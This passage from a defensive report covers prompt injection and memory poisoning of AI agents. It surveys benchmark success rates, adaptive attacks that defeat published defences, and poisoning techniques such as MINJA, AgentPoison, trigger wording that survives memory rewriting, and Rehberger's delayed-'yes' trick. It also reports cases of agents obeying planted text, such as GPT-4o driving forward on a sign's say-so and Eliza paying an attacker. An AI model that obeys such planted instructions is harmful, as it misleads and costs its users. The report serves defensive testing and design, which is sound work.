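Gray Swan has since held more rounds, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists for the first quarter of 2026 and for April, June, July and August. AI developers now use attacks collected in these rounds as a benchmark and report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The table's figures for Claude models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The other figures come from the Schneier post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and Gray Swan's tracker, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes.

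| Model | Attacks that succeed within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The best models have clearly improved, and the gap between the best and the worst is very large, but smaller differences are less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results, probably because the two companies used different sets of attacks or different settings, so a reader can't safely rank Opus 5 against Astra from these figures.

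The benchmark attacks are also old by the time a new model is tested on them. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones (models whose parameters are public). A developer may therefore have trained its new model on attacks similar to those in the test. The 11% in CAISI's experiment also came from attacks already in circulation.

Outside this benchmark, developers have reported their results very differently. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had tested four kinds of agent, OpenAI had published a single score for one kind, and Google had published no injection test. OpenAI has since dropped its test because recent models nearly always pass it.

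### Signs that drones and vehicles obey

In their CHAI experiments, Burbano and colleagues put written signs in front of cameras to test GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, both from 2024. They could send images to the models and knew their standing instructions, but did not use their parameters. For each task, they searched for wording and colours that would work across many views of a scene, then tested them on new images.

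In one task, a drone must make an emergency landing on either an empty roof or a crowded one. GPT-4o never chose the crowded roof without a sign, but chose it 71% of the time when a sign was placed there. In another, a car is waiting at a crossing while people walk across, and signs got GPT-4o to give the attacker's chosen driving command in 82% of cases.

The team also tested printed signs with a small robot car whose way was blocked by another vehicle. They took photographs with the robot's camera in different light and from different positions, and recorded the model's command. GPT-4o output the command to move forward in 88% of cases when the sign was on the other vehicle and in 92.5% when it was off to the side, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL2.5 did so in 54% and 42% of cases, compared with 17% without a sign. GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned that the car might hit something,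 but then used the sign as evidence that moving was safe.

Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater susceptibility on new images to its better text recognition. The signs' appearance also mattered, so they are partly adversarial examples. In the landing task, well-chosen words in plain black and white worked 25.5% of the time, and adjusting the colours raised this to 72.75%.

In a third task, a drone searched for a police car. The researchers put the police department's name on a civilian car, which added false information to the scene but no instruction. GPT-4o picked the wrong car in 91% of new images.

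The models in this study are at least two generations old, and newer ones resist text planted in web pages and screenshots much better. The tests that show this don't involve cameras on moving vehicles, so whoever is responsible for the delivery vehicle would have to test that separately.

### Why a low success rate can still matter

The formula for making a false road sign appear also applies here. If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

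1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker can send the purchasing agent 100 emails at almost no cost. If each email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in Gray Swan's tests of the model. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts would have raised it to almost 100%.

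The main reason is probably that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the vulnerable one, so the average is about 10%, not the 63% expected if every scenario had a 1% success rate. An operator whose agent does the vulnerable task every day is still at high risk, because an attacker who finds that task can ignore the other nine.

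Repeated attempts are more dangerous than the formula suggests because attackers learn from their failures, and software can now do this learning for them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), groups of AI agents attacked other models and shared a leaderboard of the approaches that worked. Gemini 4 Argon attacked more successfully than weaker models, partly because it consulted the leaderboard more often and rephrased its text to avoid suspicion.

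The outcomes of attempts on different agents are also correlated. If 10,000 agents run the same model and read the same poisoned page, an attack that works on one will probably work on many of them. The operator of one agent may see nothing unusual for months, while the company that supplies the model sees thousands of cases in a single day. An operator can make repeated attempts harder, for example by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message.

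### Defences and the attacks that beat them

Developers can try to make the model more resistant, or they can change or screen what reaches it. Some train the model to rank instructions, and some put markers around untrusted text, which Microsoft calls spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Raghavan and Schneier doubted both ranking and marking. Others screen incoming text with a detector, a second and usually smaller model that blocks whatever looks like an attack.

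In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten dealt with prompt injection and two mainly with jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the rules. The researchers used adaptive attacks, in most of which a program repeatedly proposes attacks, scores how close each came to working, and modifies the promising ones. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants.

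| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers separate trusted from untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Over 90% |
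| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text stops a model from repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Against the standard attacks in AgentDojo, spotlighting and prompt sandwiching kept the attack success rate as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign kept it to 2%. Someone who tested the purchasing agent with only those attacks would have had no reason to expect the results in the table.

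Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power and, when testing detectors, access to the detector's confidence score after each try. A stranger who sends one email has neither, though an attacker who practises in private on the same model and detector can get much of that feedback. The figures therefore show that a determined attacker can get past the defences, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary attacks succeed. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence because they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

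On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues therefore argue that testing language models is more like ordinary computer security, where experts write an attack for each target, than like research on adversarial images, where researchers can mostly rely on a standard program. This comparison is from 2025, and the more recent results with groups of AI agents suggest that automated attackers may be catching up.

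### What developers have tried since

Nasr and colleagues noted that adversarial training had protected image models only when it searched for new attacks during training. OpenAI now trains its language models in roughly this way. An automated attacker called GPT-Red looks for injections that work, and the model learns to resist them while still finishing the user's task.

In OpenAI's internal tests, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21% with GPT-6 Astra, but these tests also use GPT-Red. At 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, whereas the success rate for Gray Swan's collected attacks reached 8.5%. The comparison is rough because the scenarios differ, but the outside attacks were probably harder for Astra to resist than OpenAI's own.

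Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH. They attacked the same small model with two automated tools, which found 7,132 and 4,282 successful attacks, and then trained one copy of the model on each collection. At its worst, the copy trained on the larger collection fell for unfamiliar attacks in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons. The researchers think the larger collection consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks.

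They then built a system called PIPETTE, which rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still got through in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. These results are much better than those of most defences in the table, but the test was small and PIPETTE's own designers ran it.

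A defence can also stop an agent from doing its legitimate work. In the same study, the detector PromptGuard blocked one attack slightly more often than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished only 16% of its users' tasks because the detector discarded the whole document along with the planted sentence. The purchasing agent could lose a supplier's real invoice this way. Even a detector that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages would block two a day if the agent receives 200 of them daily.

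Developers increasingly combine several defences. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The company's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, and its improved ones to 1.4%. With Opus 5, no attacks succeeded in browser tests across 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, up to 2.3% of situations could still be vulnerable, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic also chose the scenarios itself, so they may not cover new kinds of attack.

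Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes detectors that scan pages and emails, followed by checks in the model. Google says no detector catches every attempt, so it also uses fixed rules outside the model to restrict which links Gemini can open.

### Testing the purchasing agent

A company that buys an agent can rarely retrain its model, but it can test the agent with the company's own tools and data. The inventory lists the places where outsiders can plant text, such as emails, product reviews and messages from the invoice agent. For each place, testers need to choose a harmful action to try to make the agent take, such as paying a new account or sending an email that leaks the company's prices. They should work in a copy of the system with dummy accounts.

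Published attacks are a sensible first round, because if they succeed, no further testing is needed to show that the agent is vulnerable. The second round should use adaptive attacks, as in the vehicle tests, and testers should have an AI model to help them. They should count how many different techniques they tried, since many rewordings of one technique may amount to a single test.

The agent's tool calls are a better record of whether an attack succeeded than its final reply, which may not show what happened. Testers also need to agree in advance on a separate rule for partial successes. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two ways of judging the same 14,560 runs gave similar rates of complete success, at 5.6% and 5.3%, but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%.

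As with the vehicle, an average can hide a weak point, so testers should report results separately for each harmful action and state the number of attempts. CAISI's 57% figure combined harmless emails with much worse actions. One of the worst, downloading and running a malicious program, was among those that often succeeded. Testers should also record how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with the defences on and with them off.

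Each trial should continue after the agent has finished the clerk's request, because an agent that orders the right brackets may still have copied the planted sentence into its notes.

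## Protecting what an agent remembers

A session is one continuous stretch of work, such as the clerk's request for brackets. An injected instruction usually stops working when the session ends, because the software clears the text the model was reading. But if the agent has copied the instruction into its notes, the instruction comes back in later sessions as part of the agent's own records.

### What an agent stores and how it finds it again

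*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's long-term memory into facts, experience and procedures. Many agents can also search a collection of documents that other people maintain. The purchasing agent might have all four.

| Kind of memory | Example | Usual author | Effect of a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and preferences | A supplier's delivery days | The agent, from requests and from what it reads | Misleads later tasks on that subject |
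| Past cases | How the agent settled a late delivery, and the result | The agent, after finishing a task | The agent repeats a bad decision as if it had worked |
| Procedures | Saved steps for reordering brackets | The agent, after a task it expects to repeat | The agent carries out the attacker's step every time |
| Searchable documents | Catalogues and company policies | Staff, suppliers or the public | Misleads any answer that relies on the document |

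Memory soon holds more text than a model can read at once, so the software has to choose. A common method turns each entry, and each new request, into a list of numbers called an embedding, which places texts with similar meanings close together. The software then scores every entry against the request:

similarity = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

Here *q* is the embedding of the request and *e* is the embedding of the entry. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The model receives the *k* entries with the highest scores, so an attacker who can guess what the user will ask can word a poisoned entry to score higher than legitimate entries on the same subject.

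### The four stages of an attack

A poisoned entry does harm only if the agent writes it, keeps it, retrieves it and acts on it.

Dash and colleagues identify four ways an agent may write to its memory. It may read a text that contains an explicit instruction to remember a statement. It may follow the developer's standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. The software may compress a long history into a summary and save that. Or the agent may turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. An attacker needs to give a command only in the first case. If the agent saves whatever seems relevant, an attacker can get a false statement saved by making it look useful.

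The memory software may later merge the entry with others, reword it, overwrite it or delete it. If the entry remains and ranks high enough, the model reads it alongside the user's next request. The model may still ignore it, for example because a tool returns a different answer.

This delay makes the attack hard to notice, because the purchasing agent may do everything correctly on the day it reads a poisoned email. One message also gives the attacker many chances, because the same note can affect every later order. As with summaries, the note often doesn't show where its information came from.

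Some invented numbers show how the repetition adds up. Suppose the agent writes a poisoned email into its notes with probability *w* = 60%. For each later task on the subject, it retrieves the note with probability *r* = 30% and acts on a retrieved note with probability *a* = 50%. The chance that one particular later task goes wrong is

w × r × a = 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 9%

The chance that at least one of *n* later tasks goes wrong is

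w × [1 − (1 − r × a)ⁿ]

For 20 tasks this is about 58%. The previous section's formula for repeated emails, which would give 85%, does not apply here because the agent writes the note only once. If that write fails, all 20 tasks are safe, so the total can never exceed 60%.

This affects the choice of defence. Halving the chance of writing cuts the 58% to 29%, while halving the chance of retrieval cuts it only to 47%, because even a rarely retrieved note has 20 chances to come up. Deleting the note after five tasks cuts it to 33%. The formula treats the tasks as independent, but real tasks are not, because a note that ranks first for one bracket order will probably rank first for the next.

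### Who can write to the memory

In the early studies, the attacker had direct access to the store. In 2024 Wei Zou and colleagues published *PoisonedRAG*, an attack on systems that answer questions by searching documents. When they added five false texts for each target question to a collection of millions, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Each text had to resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved, and then lead the model to the wrong answer.

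In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked agents that consult stored examples, including a driving agent and one that works with medical records. They searched for a trigger phrase that would make the agent retrieve the examples they had planted, and reported an average success rate above 80% with fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. For the driving agent, they took genuine cases in which the right action was to stop and added the trigger to them, so that the agent learned to associate the trigger with stopping. A reviewer who checked only whether each case recommended the right action would have approved them all.

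An attacker could plausibly gain direct access to a document collection with many contributors, but much less plausibly to one person's private notes. MINJA, an attack that Shen Dong and colleagues published in 2025, needs only ordinary queries to an agent whose users share one memory. In a medical setting, for example, the attacker asks normal-looking questions about a patient and adds a claim that this patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The attacker shortens the claim from one question to the next, until the memory holds a brief and plausible record. A clinician who later asks about the first patient can receive the second patient's data. Dong and colleagues reported that over 95% of their attempts reached the memory and that over 70% of the attacks succeeded on most datasets.

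An outsider with no account can still plant false memories in an agent by sending it email. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, loaded five memory systems with a simulated working week and ran each on four models. In each of 16 scenarios, they then sent one poisoned email or calendar invitation, such as a message claiming that a colleague's email address had changed. About 98% of the poisoned messages entered memory, and the agents acted on them about 60% of the time. The conditions favoured the attacker, because the agents turned incoming messages into memories automatically and the researchers followed each message with the kind of request it was meant to influence.

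Attackers can also fake the other kinds of memory. Srivastava and He (2025) planted false records of successful past tasks, which an agent may copy because the recorded methods appear to have worked. In *Hidden in Memory*, the attacker uses a document, web page or code repository to make an assistant store an invented memory about its user.

### Why the same attack succeeds in one test and fails in another

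Published success rates for memory poisoning range from zero to 100%, and much of the variation comes from what was already in the memory. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the MINJA attack on a medical-records agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B, two models from 2024. When the agent started with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to under 7% and zero, respectively.

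The legitimate entries displaced the poisoned ones from the three places in the agent's context. When the software retrieved ten entries instead of three, the success rates rose again to 38% and 27%. Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be much harder to poison. That is plausible for a well-documented patient, but a new patient with no records would resemble the empty memory, and they tested only one pair of patients. Their agent also compared texts letter by letter instead of using embeddings, which may have favoured entries worded like the clinician's question.

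Memory software that selects and rewords what it stores can also stop an attack. *MemPoison* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks on agents with 2,000 legitimate entries in memory. One of them, AgentPoison, succeeded between 43% and 72% of the time on a store that kept every text verbatim, depending on the agent's subject. On three memory systems that extract and rewrite facts, its success rate never exceeded 31%, and it often failed completely. The software dropped the attack's trigger as irrelevant, reworded it, or stored it separately from the false content.

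They then designed an attack for such software. It combines the trigger and the false content in one coherent statement and makes the trigger look like a name, because rewriting usually leaves names unchanged. This succeeded between 77% and 95% of the time on the same three systems. Like the defences in the previous section, selective memory therefore stops attacks that weren't designed to get around it, but gives much less protection against an adaptive attacker. The attack still needs the trigger to appear in a later request, and an outsider has to put it there through another document or message.

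An agent's design also affects its exposure to memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same model with 3,240 cases. OpenClaw wrote the poisoned content to memory in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once in memory, the content influenced a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model starts a search.

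Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the writing stage alone, so their headline figure is not comparable with the 70% for MINJA. Multiplying the success rates for the two stages for each kind of attack, then averaging the results, gives a success rate for the whole attack of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Whether an agent acts on a memory depends partly on what else it can consult. In a Stanford course project, *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker that became good at getting entries stored and retrieved. The agent often saw the poisoned entries and still gave the correct answer, because it could look up the true value with a tool. The purchasing agent could check stock levels in the same way, but not a supplier's reputation.

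How well a model protects an agent can depend on whether it also controls what goes into memory. Wang, Chen and colleagues also attacked Hermes through its ordinary chat. The attack succeeded every time with three of the seven models they tried, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4 and only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. In an earlier test, where separate software wrote the memories and Opus 4.6 only answered from what it retrieved, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Opus 4.6 was therefore much better at keeping malicious content out of memory than at resisting it once stored. A buyer who chooses a resistant model for the conversation but has a cheaper one write the memories may lose most of the benefit.

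### Entries that look harmless when the agent stores them

Checking each entry as it arrives works best when the entry is plainly bad on its own. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *MemPoison*, built 1,227 test cases to study entries that are harder to spot. Some cases contain a single false entry. In others, the attacker splits the false content into several plausible statements. For example, three emails might tell the purchasing agent that a supplier has a second warehouse, that it ships faster, and that its orders go to a certain address. In the remaining cases, the entry does nothing until a particular situation arises, such as the month-end report.

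Across ten models without defences, the single entries produced the attacker's result 45% of the time, the split entries 52% and the dormant ones 77%. Split attacks fail unless the agent retrieves all the pieces together. If it retrieves each of three pieces 70% of the time, independently, it retrieves all three only 34% of the time. Newer models were not clearly safer. GPT-5 had the highest overall rate, at 67%, and the older GPT-4o had the lowest, at 55%. Gao and colleagues also found that content from tools and other agents corrupted behaviour more often than content from the user's own messages.

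Slow attacks are also hard to detect in testing. A University of Regina researcher and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary analysed 2,614 simulated attack sequences, according to the Regina researcher's article, republished by Stuff. The attacks built up in a chain, rewrote the agent's policies, waited for a trigger or gradually shifted its behaviour. The gradual and triggered attacks could pass evaluations that judged one step at a time. In some sequences the agent's behaviour looked worse, then better, before the attack succeeded. The article gives no success rates, so it supports testing across whole sequences more than an estimate of risk.

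*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this kind of testing. It places one poisoned passage in a tool result, then gives the agent ordinary tasks, in sequences of up to 60 sessions, and counts only what happens after the session in which the passage appeared. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, and tailoring the passage to the system raised its success by roughly 2% to 31%. Testers of the purchasing agent should likewise run ordinary orders for many sessions after each planted email, because a test that ends with the first order covers only the writing stage.

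### Cases in real products

Most known memory attacks on products are demonstrations. In May 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI that a web page or document could make ChatGPT store false memories about its user. OpenAI closed the report as a safety issue rather than a security flaw. That September he showed that a stored instruction could make the ChatGPT app for Mac send the user's later conversations to his server. OpenAI stopped the app from sending data this way, but outside content could still write to the memory.

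In February 2025 Rehberger demonstrated a delayed version on Google's Gemini. A document contained instructions for the assistant to save a false memory when the user next gave an ordinary reply such as "yes", so that saving it appeared to follow from the user's own words. When Dash and colleagues later tested this technique, it was the most successful way of getting content into OpenClaw's memory, with a 68% success rate.

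When users share an agent's memory, one user can attack another through it. Princeton's AI blog describes an experiment on Eliza, an agent that can send payments. One user planted a false rule disguised as a system message, and when another user later made a normal request, the agent sent the funds to the attacker's wallet. The rule also persisted from one chat platform to another.

Cisco has disclosed MemoryTrap, an attack on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, and the flaw it exploited has a fix. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco says the attack reached the agent's lasting memory and other sources of instructions that the agent trusts. A single poisoned item could spread across sessions, users and the sub-agents that handle parts of a task.

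Microsoft's February 2026 report on "Summarize with AI" buttons is the best evidence here that such attacks are used outside research, because real companies planted the instructions for commercial gain. Users would rarely notice if such an attempt succeeded, because recommending a certain company first causes no loss as visible as a payment to a stranger, and the assistant may keep doing it for years.

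Lists of incidents sometimes ignore this distinction. Dash and colleagues list the Microsoft report, Rehberger's work on Gemini, and a demonstration on Amazon Bedrock by the security company Palo Alto Networks as "real-world incidents". The last two show that an attack on a real product was possible, not that a criminal carried one out.

### Checks before the agent writes

The simplest protection is to let the agent save less. In tests, Dash and colleagues found that plausible false facts entered OpenClaw's memory 8% of the time and Hermes's 65% of the time. They attribute much of the difference to Hermes's broader instructions about what to save. A company could let the purchasing agent store delivery times and product preferences, but never payment details, email addresses or standing permissions. The agent would lose little, because the finance department already keeps those records.

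Detectors built for prompt injection help only partly. PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to look for planted instructions, caught 84% of the attacks that contained explicit commands or similar signs, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past cases, because a false statement contains little that resembles an instruction. Another detector, DataFilter, wrongly flagged 53% of harmless texts. Dash and colleagues retrained or adapted three detectors for memory poisoning, but none then caught more than 62% of the attacks. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap with their own version of PromptArmor, which caught 85% of messages written as commands and 6% of those written as facts or polite requests.

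Torres and colleagues therefore propose a defence, AM-Sentry, that judges whether a memory is safe to keep. In its middle setting, a language model scores each candidate from 0 to 1 for how identifiable its origin is (*o*), how reliable it is (*r*), how much its type could steer the agent (*t*) and how useful it is (*u*). Ordinary code then calculates

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

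The code stores a candidate memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An untrusted email has *o* = 0.2 and an instruction has *t* = 1, so an instruction from a stranger scores 0.8 for vulnerability and the code rejects it. But a plain fact has *t* = 0, so a stranger's email saying that the supplier has a new bank account scores 0 for vulnerability. Even with no reliability, a fact that seems essential scores 0.6 for usefulness, so the code stores it.

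To close this gap, the strictest setting has one model check whether an entry could do harm, for instance by redirecting messages, and rejects the entry if so. A second model then checks whether the email has manipulated the first. This setting let through an average of 15% of the poisoned messages with three of the four models but 77% with the small Llama model, so the protection depends heavily on which model does the judging.

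Usefulness fell only slightly in these tests. On one memory system, a score for how closely the agent's answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most models. The Llama model's score fell more because it rejected many legitimate memories. Torres and colleagues did not test AM-Sentry against adaptive attacks.

Sunil and colleagues found that a model can badly misjudge which memories to trust. Their system gave each candidate memory a trust score and stored only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including the harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with perfect scores, and 54 of them were poisoned. Later filters that relied on the same score would have let the poisoned entries through too.

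Statistical filters have a similar trade-off. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried rejecting memory entries that a language model finds improbable, since text produced by automated search often reads oddly. A stricter threshold reduced their attack's success from 88% to 40%, but it also reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions from 86% to 71%. Using another model to reword every entry and request nearly eliminated simpler attacks, but their own attack still succeeded between 77% and 89% of the time.

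Gao and colleagues compared many defences on the same cases. In the table, accuracy is the share of tasks the agent did correctly with no poison present. The other columns show how often the attack changed the agent's behaviour.

| Defence | Accuracy | Single entry | Split entries | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 94.0% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
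| Filter out unusual entries | 94.0% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Check for contradictions before writing | 93.7% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Have a language model judge before writing | 93.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Combine source, contradiction and unusualness checks | 93.8% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The contradiction check stops nearly all single false entries but leaves more than a quarter of the dormant ones effective. Favouring reliable sources does almost nothing against a single false entry but helps a great deal against false entries split into pieces, probably because demoting one piece is enough to stop the rest from working. The combination does best because the defences complement each other. The attacks were fixed in advance, not adapted to each defence.

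### Provenance, separation, expiry and confirmation

A provenance label records where a memory entry came from, for example "email from an unknown sender, 3 March". The software has to attach the label, because a model that has read several sources together cannot reliably identify which one supplied a statement. A later summary should carry the label of its least trusted source, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy. Otherwise a stranger's claim gains authority each time the agent rewrites it, which Habler calls trust laundering.

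Labeling a note with its source protects an agent only if a rule uses the label. The purchasing agent's software could refuse to place an order that relies on a note from an unknown sender, or it could show the buyer the source. Refusing would also block some orders based on true and useful notes, since every new supplier is unknown at first.

**Separation by user.** Giving each user a separate memory stops one user from poisoning another's, so it would defeat MINJA in its basic form and the attack on Eliza. It does not stop an attack delivered in an email that the victim's own agent reads. It would also prevent staff who use the medical-records agent from reusing one another's queries, which is why that agent shares its memory. A compromise is to keep each user's preferences private and have a named person approve entries to the shared memory.

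Expiry limits how many tasks a poisoned note can affect, as the invented example showed. Letting software choose which memories to discard is less dependable. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested a mechanism that discarded less important memories, and their attack still succeeded 90% of the time after 40 rounds of harmless conversation, because an attacker can make an entry look important. Looking important does not delay a fixed expiry date. However, if the agent writes a fresh copy of a note whenever it uses it, the copy must keep the original's expiry date, or the poison can persist indefinitely. Useful notes also expire, and someone has to enter them again.

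**User confirmation.** A person can stop a false entry if they see it before the agent saves it. A bare "yes" in the conversation is not enough, because the user may be agreeing to something else, as Rehberger's attack on Gemini shows. Ordinary software should ask for the confirmation and show the exact words the agent will save, along with their source. The studies here do not measure how often people would catch a false entry. An employee who has to approve dozens of notes a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to ask only about entries that could move money, change a contact or grant a permission. If an email gives a new bank account for a supplier, the screen can show only what the email claimed, so someone still needs to phone the supplier to check it.

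### Checks when the agent retrieves

A check at retrieval can use information that was missing when the agent wrote the entry, namely the current request and the other entries that the software has chosen. It may therefore detect that three harmless-looking notes together redirect an order. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen uses a language model to drop entries that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information, or make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources. Together with the strictest check before writing, it reduced the whole attack's success rate to below 12% on three models. With the Llama model the average was 20%, so the screen caught many of the entries that the weak writing check had let through.

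This check adds cost and delay because it runs on every task, and it may remove a memory the agent needs. Banning all instructions from memory would also prevent the agent from remembering, for example, that a manager wants orders above a certain sum split between two suppliers. Torres and colleagues keep such an entry if its source is trusted, so the screen depends on accurate records of where entries came from.

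Retrieving fewer entries is an easier measure, and it worked in the January test of MINJA. It helps only when good entries on the subject exist to fill the three retrieval slots. The agent may also miss an older note that matters.

### Recovering from a poisoned memory

Deleting a poisoned entry works well if someone identifies it in time. In cases where the attack had succeeded, Gao and colleagues removed the poisoned entries from what the agent retrieved and repeated the request. The answer became correct in 96% of cases with a single false entry, 89% with split entries and 92% with dormant ones. But they already knew which entries to remove, and the agent had not yet had time to build on them.

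Malicious content in an agent's memory can spread to other entries over time. Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, in which the agent retrieves the original entry, from propagation, in which it retrieves a later entry that repeats its content. Suppose the purchasing agent acts on a false bank account and then saves a record of the payment. Deleting the original note leaves the payment record, which seems to confirm the account. According to Dash and colleagues, saved procedures can be worse, because some agents revise the steps after each run and treat any run without an error as proof that the steps are right. Later steps may then come to depend on the ones the attacker planted.

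An investigator can find everything derived from a poisoned entry only if the software recorded, for each write, which entries and outside texts were in the model's context. The investigator can then trace those records forward, as in the inventory, and mark every entry the poisoned one could have influenced. This method may also mark unaffected entries, since the model may have ignored the poisoned entry when it wrote them. If the agent loads its whole memory at the start of each session, as Hermes does, every entry written after the poisoning is suspect. The list is much shorter if the agent retrieves only a few entries at a time.

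Developers can slow the spread of malicious content through an agent's memory in advance. When Yang and colleagues save a session, they leave out the memories that the agent retrieved for it, so old entries aren't copied into new ones. The agent's own messages and actions can still carry content from those memories into the new entry.

Restoring an earlier copy of the memory avoids the tracing, but it deletes every legitimate entry made since that copy and requires a copy from before the poisoning. If a poisoned entry stays dormant until the annual audit, a company that keeps backups for 30 days will have only poisoned ones. A better method, where it is affordable, is to restore the old copy and then feed the agent the original emails and requests again without the poisoned ones. This requires the company to have kept the originals, which may contain private data it would prefer to delete.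 The rebuilt memory will also differ somewhat from the old one, because a model does not summarise the same text identically each time.

Summaries make recovery hard because they mix sources within a single sentence. Suppose the purchasing agent writes a summary each evening from the day's work and the previous summary. A poisoned email on the first of the month can then affect every later summary. "The supplier is reliable and has moved its account" combines the experience of several deliveries with a false claim from the email, and deleting the sentence removes both. Repeated summarising does not remove the poison either. After 40 rounds in which the software kept merging memories, the attack by Wang, Chen and colleagues still succeeded 92% of the time, while the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions had fallen from 93% after ten rounds to 81%. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the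 merging itself, which blurred details and sometimes invented them. Keeping the original entries behind each summary avoids much of this trouble, because the software can rewrite the summary without the bad entry, but it requires more storage.

A practical order of work for the purchasing agent would be as follows.

1. Stop the agent from acting on its notes, and move the suspect entry to quarantine instead of deleting it, because investigators will need it.
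2. Find the email or page it came from, and search for other entries from the same sender.
3. Follow the records forward to every note, summary, past case and procedure written with the entry in view.
4. Remove or rebuild those entries, or restore an earlier copy and replay the clean inputs.
5. Review the orders and payments the agent made in the meantime, and warn the owners of any agent it sent messages to.

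The last step is easy to forget. Restoring the memory does not reverse a payment or correct the invoice agent's notes. That agent may have saved the false account and could send it back the next day.

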